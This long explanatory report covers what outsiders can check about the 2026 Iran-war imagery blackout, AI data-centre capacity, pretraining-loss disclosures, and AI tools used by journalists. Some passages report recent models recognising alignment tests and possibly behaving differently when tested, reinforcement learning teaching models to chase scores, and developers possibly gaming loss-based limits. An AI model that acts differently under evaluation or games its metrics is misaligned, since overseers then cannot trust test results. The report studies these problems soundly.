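### The 2026 imagery restrictions

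Satellite images embarrassed the Pentagon several times in the first week of the Iran war. On 2 March CNN published pictures of a wrecked operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given the full death toll. A day later the *New York Times* listed damage to US bases across the Gulf. Much of this imagery came from Planet.

On 6 March Planet announced that it would hold new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) explains that customers could usually see its high-resolution pictures within a few hours. In a note to customers dated 9 March, the company extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and allied bases, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite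 companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet and its main American competitor, Vantor, both said at this stage that no government had ordered the restrictions.

The US government's role became explicit on 4 April, when Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely and that Planet would comply. Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) dates the withholding from 9 March. Planet would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor maintained that it was following its own policies.

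Since 1992 American satellite operators have needed a federal licence, which gives the government "shutter control", the power to order them to withhold images for national security. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. When it revised the rules in 2020, the government promised to limit any such restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary. A voluntary request avoids those limits, much as the request to OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 avoided a formal licence. Planet had good reason to agree because most of its revenue comes from defence and intelligence customers, including foreign ones. Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026) puts their share at $94.2 million of roughly $127 million in the quarter Planet reported in June.

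The official reason for holding the pictures indefinitely was that Iran might use them to choose targets. That is a serious concern, since an image can show where troops will be sleeping later the same day. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that embarrassment probably explained the indefinite hold. His argument is convincing for troops and ships, which move, but less so for a radar station, because Iran could still use a two-week-old picture to check whether it had missed.

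But Iran had other ways to find out. It has its own satellite images, and CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used an American company's. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). If he is right, the restrictions hindered journalists and aid groups more than they hindered Iran. The motive remains uncertain because the Pentagon and other agencies declined to discuss the request.

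In June Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, defended the policy by saying that "all our core customers" still had immediate access to images of the region and that the delay was really about publication. Planet gave media clients images as needed when it saw no security problem. Its core customers could therefore check a government's account of a strike on the day it happened, while most reporters could not.

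### Substitutes for the missing images

Investigators found other sources, but their images cost money, showed less detail or took longer to get. Airbus, a European company, sold high-resolution pictures for a few hundred dollars each. The European Union's Copernicus programme gives away images from its Sentinel satellites. These images are sharp enough to show an oil spill or a flattened village but not a damaged roof.

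The *Washington Post* used Iranian propaganda to check official accounts of damage to US bases. Iranian state-affiliated media had published satellite pictures of the damage, and the *Post* matched 128 of them to real places. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the *Post* checked 109 against images from Sentinel-2, an optical satellite. The reporters also compared the Iranian pictures with the latest available Planet images and found ten damaged structures that Iran had not shown. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Iran had little reason to publish its misses, so the total is evidence of damage but not of the accuracy of Iran's missiles.

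Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduces a substitute that does not depend on either side's pictures, the Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map. Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College London, made the free tool, which updates one Ballinger built for Gaza in 2023. Both use Sentinel-1, a European satellite that sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. This radar works at night and through cloud. A standing building and a pile of rubble return different echoes, so a lasting change in the echo may indicate damage.

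Echoes also vary for harmless reasons, such as rain or parked lorries. The method, which Ballinger describes in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024), therefore asks whether the change at each pixel is large compared with that pixel's usual variation. The standard statistic for such a comparison is

*t* = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average readings before and after the event, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. Suppose a pixel's average falls from −8 to −10 decibels, with a standard deviation of 1 and eight images from each period. The denominator is √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5, so *t* is −4, which is strong evidence of a change. At a busy port where the standard deviation is 4, the same fall gives a *t* of −1, which could easily be chance. The sign matters little, because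 destruction can make an echo weaker or stronger.

A large *t* can still mislead when the map covers a wide area. Each pixel is about 10 metres across, so a city of 10 by 10 kilometres has about a million of them. With eight images on each side of the comparison, roughly 1,300 pixels in an undamaged city would have a *t* above 4 or below −4 by chance, if the readings varied as the test assumes. Investigators should therefore look for clusters that coincide with buildings. In tests against known damage, a damaged building scored higher than an undamaged one about 88% of the time in Ukraine and 81% in Gaza. That is accurate enough to estimate destruction across a district, but confirming damage to any one building requires further evidence.

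Radar cannot show who destroyed a building, what weapon they used or whether anyone was inside. It may miss a hole in a wall, and it can mistake demolition or new construction for an attack. Ballinger's Gaza tool worked alongside high-resolution American photographs, and without those photographs users struggle to tell what kind of building was destroyed and what hit it, according to Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*. In Minab, radar might have shown that the school had changed, but it could not have identified the weapon as a Tomahawk.

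The test is also slow, because Sentinel-1 passes over a place on the same track only every 6 to 12 days, so collecting eight images after an attack takes at least six weeks. A user can run the test with fewer images, but chance then affects the result more. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened.

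### Has access returned?

In early July, Planet restored public access to some of its satellite images, about 250,000 taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). BBC journalists used them to study strikes on nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Anyone can now check much of what happened in the spring, but the access came months after the public most needed it.

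In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a *New York Times* opinion video from November, Ballinger describes a blackout that lasted much of the year and covered Gaza, southern Lebanon and places with US troops. Militarnyi wrote in its 29 November summary that Planet had "partially restored" access. Some newer images do reach the press, such as a Planet image of a Saudi airport, taken on 18 September, in Abdel-Ghani's article about the restrictions.

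Access could also shrink again. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* points out that private satellite companies have no duty to release images promptly. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which might give officials more influence over what those companies publish.

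### What the successes required

All three successful investigations depended on evidence that their subjects did not fully control. Russian drivers filmed the convoy, foreign satellites photographed the compounds that Baidu had hidden, and Planet photographed Minab before its first hold, which began six days after the strike. The Boston volunteers also had public evidence, but they lacked independent sources that pointed to the same person.

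Skill mattered more than computing power. Investigators had to notice that a grey tile was not an ordinary gap in the map, or know which parts of a Buk launcher differ from one vehicle to the next. Bellingcat traced the launcher in 2014, years before capable language models existed, so this kind of work did not require strong AI. AI might have saved time in Xinjiang, where people had to sort through tens of thousands of locations.

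The time needed varied widely. The false accusations in Boston emerged within hours, journalists linked the Minab strike to the United States within days, Bellingcat took almost four months to name the Russian brigade, and the Xinjiang work took longer still.

AI developers leave far less evidence in public view than armies do. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but Tarn discarded 38 of its test results where no passer-by could have filmed it.

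Even a well-proven finding may have little effect on the people it concerns. The three men convicted over MH17 have served no time for it because Russia will not hand them over. That case did at least go to trial in a Dutch court. No court has tried anyone for the detentions in Xinjiang, and the Pentagon has not yet published its findings about the school in Minab.

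## How much of AI development can outsiders measure?

Outsiders can use satellite pictures and permits to estimate how much power a large AI data centre uses and roughly how many chips it holds. They can also test any model that a company sells. Neither method reveals what the chips are used for or how good the unreleased models are. Most of what the public knows about those two things comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish in November and December 2026.

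### From a satellite picture to a number of chips

A data centre is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, which large machines outside the building have to remove. The research group Epoch AI relies on this for its free database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, infer how much power each site can use, and check the estimate against permits and company statements. The database began with 13 American sites and now covers 96 in several countries.

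Analysts first have to recognise a data centre's equipment in satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what to look for when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large round fans. Backup generators are thin rectangles in rows, without fans. A huge flat-roofed building with only lorries around it is probably a warehouse. Water-cooled chillers are easy to miss because they usually stand indoors.

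The rest is arithmetic:

chips ≈ facility power ÷ (overhead factor × power per installed chip)

The overhead factor covers electricity used by cooling and other support equipment instead of the servers. Epoch AI typically uses about 1.3. The power per installed chip is higher than the chip's own rating because it includes a share of the power used by the server's memory, networking and ordinary processors. In a related estimate of OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* takes this figure from the most common server designs.

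OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, makes a good worked example. Epoch AI puts its IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment, at 824 megawatts. With the usual overhead, that is about 1,070 megawatts for the whole facility. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts, or 1.83 per chip, and other equipment in the hall brings the figure to roughly 2. The estimate is therefore

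1,070,000 kW ÷ (1.3 × 2 kW) ≈ 412,000 chips

The overhead at Epoch AI's sites ranges from 20% to 50%, so the true number of chips could be anywhere from 357,000 to 446,000 even if the estimate of facility power is exactly right. A wrong guess about the type of chip would cause a larger error. If the halls held Nvidia's older H100 chips, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each, the same power would supply 588,000 of them, but together they would have less than 60% of the estimated computing power.

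Crusoe, the company building the site, said in 2025 that each of the site's eight buildings could hold up to 50,000 GB200 chips, or 400,000 in all. The estimate is only 3% higher, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because company disclosures are among Epoch's sources and Crusoe's number may have influenced the power estimate.

The group's forecasts are a harder test. In November 2025 it expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power during 2026. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle and xAI's Colossus 2 have done so, and Abilene probably has. Microsoft's Fayetteville site, a borderline case, seems to have fallen short. Meta's Prometheus was due to pass the mark in May but is not among the five largest sites today. The fifth-largest has 473 megawatts of IT power, or about 710 in total with the highest overhead, so Prometheus must be well behind schedule. Colossus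 2 has computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips, about a fifth less than the forecast for 2026. These errors probably come more from builders' timetables than from the measurement of cooling towers, but anyone using the database to predict AI progress should allow for them.

### Huawei's site in Horinger

Outside estimates are most useful when the operator discloses little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, tracks a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building.

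Many satellites record different colours of light at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Streaks on the cooling towers showed that Building 1 was running by 11 June 2025. In March 2026 water vapour was condensing above Building 1's towers but not above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By 12 May Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 was running by 18 August. Together the three buildings have an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

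The figure for computing power is much less certain than the dates. The analysts estimate that the buildings contain Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Images of the roof don't show how much of the rack space is in use, so the analysts assume about 76%, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, which also contains other companies' data centres. The same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents if Huawei had filled every rack, and about 53,000 if it had filled half of them.

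On these estimates, Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Abilene needs 0.8. The difference would be an important fact about the efficiency of Chinese chips, but it depends on the guesses about chip type and occupancy. Measuring in H100-equivalents also has problems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia's H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents but is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users.

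The analysts based their forecast partly on a routine local government announcement, which mentioned that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September. They allowed three more months to install servers and expect the building to start operating in late December.

### Thermal images in Memphis

Campaigners in Memphis, Tennessee, used aerial photographs to challenge xAI, which was running its first Colossus data centre partly on gas turbines. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Photographs that the Southern Environmental Law Center published that spring showed 35. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the rest.

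An idle turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph, so the law centre followed up with thermal images, which showed at least 33 of the turbines giving off heat. In July the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

The thermal images could disprove the mayor's statement because it was specific enough to check. They could not show how much pollution the turbines emitted over a year or what xAI was using the electricity for. FAS also used Colossus and a site in the United Arab Emirates as its two case studies, and found that company announcements did not always match satellite images.

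### From chips to training runs

To estimate how large a model a developer is training, outsiders need to know more than how many chips it has. The standard calculation multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they run and the share of their capacity that the software uses. This is easy when a company reports both the number of chips and the running time, as in an Epoch AI example of 128 chips used for two days, but most frontier developers no longer report either figure.

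A site's chips give only a very loose upper limit on how much training happens there. If Abilene's chips worked together on one model at 40% of their capacity, they would perform 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in about three days. In three months, the site could complete 30 training runs of that size, or one run 30 times as large. It would look the same from above if the chips were used for the whole period to answer customers' questions instead.

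Outsiders often can't tell who is using a data center or for what. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power from cloud companies. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but they also use it to serve cloud customers and to recommend videos and posts. Epoch AI guesses that the two companies' AI laboratories get roughly half of that computing power, and calls this estimate a first pass.

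Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that people often overestimate the computing power behind its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Laws in California and New York use the same figure to help define a frontier model, so whether they cover a model may depend on a number that only its developer knows.

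### Testing released models

Released models are much easier to study. Anyone with an account can test one, and Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The index cannot reliably distinguish between models with similar scores. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, scores 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7.

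Outsiders can learn more from longer trends in public scores, sometimes even about how a company trains its models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores show a similar change in late 2025. Many people credit the change at Anthropic to AI agents helping with the company's research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) Outsiders can tell from the public scores when Anthropic sped up, but not which explanation is right.

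The choice of test also affects how fast progress appears. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which allows models no outside tools and only five attempts to write working code.

Inferring a model's size from its answers is even harder. One estimate, based on how well GPT-5.5 answered factual questions, put the model at 9.7 trillion parameters. Other researchers corrected several errors in the method and got about 1.5 trillion, but they did not trust that figure either.

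Tests also depend on the model behaving as it would when not being tested. METR's *Notes* describes how, in November, researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake, so a model that behaves well in an outsider's alignment test may have recognised the test.

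Outsiders' most serious limitation is that they can test only what a company has released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the public a rare chance to see how much they miss, because it includes three models the company has never released. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) lists the internal models' scores as 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November.

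Anthropic's staff therefore had a better model in September than anyone outside could buy in early December, which puts the public at least two months behind on this measure. The November model leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, while Fable 5.1 had improved on Fable 5 by only 4.7. Outsiders need figures like these to measure the model access gap, but these cover only one company, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

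### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Anthropic published its figures in reply to OpenAI. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and loss measures how inaccurate its predictions are.

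Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text that the model has not seen, the tester looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the company's GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. Assuming these losses are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47% and then 48%.

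Outsiders can measure loss on an open-weight model because they can run it themselves and read the probabilities. They cannot do this for OpenAI's closed models, because the company sells access to the finished product and keeps the pretrained version private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admits that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

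Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted a line with one bend to the record of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR also found no matching bend in two indices of what finished models can do. Its researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use long answers, which affects test scores but not loss.

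The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend was an artefact of the measurement, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code was small. It also changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and nobody outside the company knows whether it adjusted the figures for this change. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw thinks the acceleration is real but has a mundane cause. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then used two years of accumulated research and computing power at once.

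Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three models between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 with Fable 5.2. Its best internal model is at 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it unlikely that a quirk in OpenAI's sample explains the whole bend. This does not rule out gw's theory, and testing it would require the date, size and data of each training run, which neither company has published.

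### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. The best of the three objections is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between 0.876 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

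Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models with equal loss and finds that their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). It is unclear whether closed models follow the same pattern.

Developers could also make their loss look worse than it is. Customers never see the pretrained model, so spoiling its score does the company almost no harm. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, however capable it was, because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

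Kaplan's last worry is that a limit on pretraining would make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

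The second and third objections apply more to using loss as a limit than to using it as information, because a company that faces no limit has little reason to worsen its own score. For public oversight, loss is flawed because it doesn't capture reinforcement learning and each company measures it on private data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every developer's models. Until someone does, outsiders have to take both curves on trust.

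### What remains out of reach

Outsiders can learn less from physical evidence about a developer's internal decisions than about its facilities. Permits can show that a developer plans another building, but not what the building is for. Internal use of AI models leaves almost no trace outside the company, so the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's transcripts.

| Subject | What outsiders can see | What they can infer | What they cannot reach without the developer |
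|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Halls, generators, cooling equipment and construction work | When the next building will open | How full the racks are |
| Power | Spinning fans, water vapour and hot turbines | Total capacity, if they can estimate the overhead | Electricity used by each task |
| Chips | Almost nothing | Approximate number, if they know the type | Exact number and type |
| Training runs | Nothing | A loose upper limit on size | Number, size and purpose of the runs |
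| Model behaviour | Released models' answers | Trends in capability, and some changes in training | Unreleased models, and what a model does when it does not suspect a test |
| Internal use | Nothing | Very little beyond what the company publishes | Which staff and agents use a model, and for what |
| Intentions | Public statements and building permits | Planned capacity | The reasons for a decision |

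## How much does AI help journalists and citizens analyse evidence?

AI can save journalists and volunteers a lot of time searching millions of pages, and it can usually name the country where a photograph was taken. It helps much less with proving that a finding is true. The best evidence comes from geolocation trials, where the testers know the right answer, and from the 2026 release of files on the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which newsrooms and volunteers searched with AI.

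### Geolocation trials

Chatbots were almost useless for geolocation in 2023. In Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, neither Microsoft's Bing nor Google's Bard could identify Edmonton's city hall until the tester described its pyramid-shaped roof. Bing also listed camera settings for a picture whose file contained none.

In June 2025 Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 of its staff's unpublished travel photographs, 500 trials in all. It used Google Lens, which looks for matching pictures online, as a comparison. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). The winner was OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Gemini and Claude models often got no further than the continent, according to a summary in *Saturday OSINT Special!*

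Two months later, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* repeated the trial without five photographs that Bellingcat had since published. It scored each answer from 0 for no attempt to 10 for a correct and specific place. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to recognise the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high. For example, GPT-5 Thinking placed a city street in the wrong country, while o4-mini-high named the street. Even GPT-5 Pro, at €200 a month, did no better than o4-mini-high on five of the hardest pictures. OpenAI had by then withdrawn o4-mini-high, so investigators could not go back to it. Twenty photographs are too few to rank 24 models precisely, but the drop was large enough to show that a newer model can be worse at a particular task.

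All those models are now out of date. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 more recent ones in November on 282 tasks. The models could turn, zoom and move through Google Street View pictures. On 42 of the tasks the researchers could compare them with finalists in the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View picture comes from. A guess that misses by *d* kilometres scores about

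*S* = 5,000 × e^(−10*d*/14,917)

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to a miss of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 kilometres. The comparison is rough, because the players had only a minute per round but could use a map. Claude Fable 5, which is generally more capable than Opus 4.8, averaged 2,821, partly because it ran out of steps in 15 of the 42 rounds.

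An error of 70 kilometres is impressive in a game but far too large for evidence. The MH17 investigators, for example, had to match a video to a single road junction. When Mao and colleagues asked models to name a place, the five best got the country right in 82–89% of cases but the street in only 27–46%, which is three to five of the 11 street questions. Tasks that involved finding, reading or counting nearby objects are probably closer to an investigator's work, and no model scored above 35% on them.

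The main tests cut the models off from maps and the web, which an investigator would use. But of the 13 models also tested with web search, only seven did better with it in the championship rounds and only four on the other locations. The newest models, such as Fable 5.2, were not tested and may do better.

Models may also help least with pictures from the places where foreign reporters most need help, such as Xinjiang. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that ten models located pictures from North America and Western Europe more accurately than pictures from regions with less data online.

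### Correct answers with invented reasons

Models are better at giving right answers than at giving reasons that others can check. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 explanations of where 500 scenes were. The players named the right country 90–97% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 91% of the time.

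The researchers then scored how well the models' reasons matched the players'. Precision (*P*) measures how far the players' explanations supported the model's reasons, and recall (*R*) measures how many of the players' reasons the model also gave. The combined score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The players averaged 57 against one another, because experts notice different things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Four small open-weight models scored between 22 and 29, not much higher than the 18 scored by a control model that was given the location but not the picture.

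James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognise a place first and then look for supporting evidence, some of which they make up. In Georgia Tech's account of the project, he asks why an invented detail so often fits the correct guess. Investigators can use a correct answer with false reasons as a lead, but they still have to prove it by hand. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, similarly compared AI to an electric whisk that does the job faster but leaves the cook to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

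### From the Panama Papers to the Epstein files

In 2015 someone leaked 11.5 million files from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to a German newspaper, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ's *Wrangling 2.6TB of data* recounts that more than 370 journalists spent a year on these files, known as the Panama Papers. On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department published over three million pages, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos about Jeffrey Epstein, as Congress had required by law. Journalists had to do the same jobs with both sets of files.

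*Text extraction.* Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of scanned pages into text that a computer can search. ICIJ ran a free OCR program on 30 to 40 rented servers. According to its slides for a talk, processing three million files at ten seconds each would take one machine a year, or 35 machines 11 days. In 2026 the *New York Times* loaded most of the Epstein documents into its own search tool in about ten hours (Healy, 2026, *How The Times Is Digging Into Millions of Pages of Epstein Files*). AI only partly explains this speed, because the paper's engineers already had the tool and had rehearsed every week.

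Conversion errors can be serious. An email from 2013 described a woman as "19yo", but one of the government's files showed this as "=9yo", and a viral post presented it as proof that Epstein's circle was buying nine-year-olds. *DOJ Epstein Library's Formatting Glitch* (Miller, 2026) explains that software can leave an equals sign, a formatting code in emails, in place of a character. Miller found a second copy, scanned from a printout, that had the correct age. A stronger model might have guessed the missing digit, but it could not have confirmed the guess without another copy.

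*Search by meaning.* ICIJ's reporters mostly searched for exact words or names. They could upload a list of their country's politicians and get back every match, including variants such as "Cabra, Mar" for "Mar Cabra". That fails when the writer uses a word the reporter has not thought of. In search by meaning, a model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is

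cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Suppose "wire the money" becomes (0.8, 0.6), "send the funds" becomes (0.6, 0.8) and "feed the horse" becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The first two passages have a similarity of 0.96 even though they share no important words, while the first and third have a similarity of 0. In practice, each list contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The *Times* used this kind of search on images and videos as well as text.

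*Linking names.* ICIJ rebuilt Mossack Fonseca's internal database as a network of people and companies, so reporters could find everyone within two links of a given person. AI makes it much easier to build an index from loose documents. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* reports that one Reddit user indexed the people, organisations, places and dates in more than 8,100 files. But an index doesn't show why a name appears in the files. A data journalist at the German broadcaster DW warned that the number of mentions means little, since a name may appear only in a forwarded newsletter.

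The *Times* also built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about the files within minutes and cites the documents it used, according to *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* (Online Journalism Awards). Volunteers built Jikipedia, a site of AI-written entries on people in Epstein's emails. *AI wiki turns Epstein files into encyclopedia* (The Daily Star) reports that some entries list laws the person might have broken. These lists are risky because a reader may accept an accusation without opening the emails.

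*Times* reporters treat whatever the tools produce as a lead and compare every quotation with the source document. This checking has not become much faster. After two weeks, about two dozen journalists had seen only 2–3% of the material. At that rate they would need between 15 months and two years just to look at all of it, and Healy expects that verifying it would take years.

### False leads

The newsrooms have described their tools in some detail but have not given error rates, so we need a hypothetical example to show how much checking a good tool's output requires.

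Suppose a reporter has 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 are relevant. A tool finds 95% of the relevant pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It returns 95 true leads and 9,999 false ones. If *N* is the number of pages, *K* the number of relevant ones, *r* the share of those that the tool finds and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the proportion of leads that are true is

*rK* / (*rK* + *f*(*N* − *K*)) = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

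The reporter has to check about 106 pages for each relevant one. At five minutes a page, the checking takes about 840 hours in total, or 21 working weeks. Reading all million pages at a minute each would take eight years, so the tool has removed 95% of the work, but most local newspapers still could not spare the time for the rest.

A stronger model would help here mainly by wrongly flagging fewer pages. Finding all 100 relevant pages would give the reporter only five more, but cutting the false flags from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the checking from 840 hours to about 90. A second tool could also review the first tool's leads. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first tool's, about 90 true leads and 100 false ones would remain. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because both tools would read the same "=9yo".

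Checking an AI's findings can also cost more than running it. At 500 tokens a page, three million pages come to 1.5 billion tokens, which Fable 5.1 could read for about $15,000 at its list price. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the pages, there would be about 30,000 false leads to check. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or $100,000 at $40 an hour.

Getting the right documents can reduce this burden more than getting a better model. If a regulator obtained the logs of just the 500 trials in the Tarn example, the same tool would find about 36 of the 38 that the company hid and wrongly flag about five others. Someone could check all the flagged trials in an afternoon.

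### Fabricated evidence

Investigators now have to check material that was never in the files. Within days of the January release, seven fake or altered images linking politicians to Epstein had more than 21 million views on X, according to AFP's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026). Three showed New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a child with Epstein. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, exposed them by using Google's Gemini to detect an invisible watermark that marks AI content. The method works only if the image's creator used a tool that adds the watermark, so an image without one may still be AI-generated.

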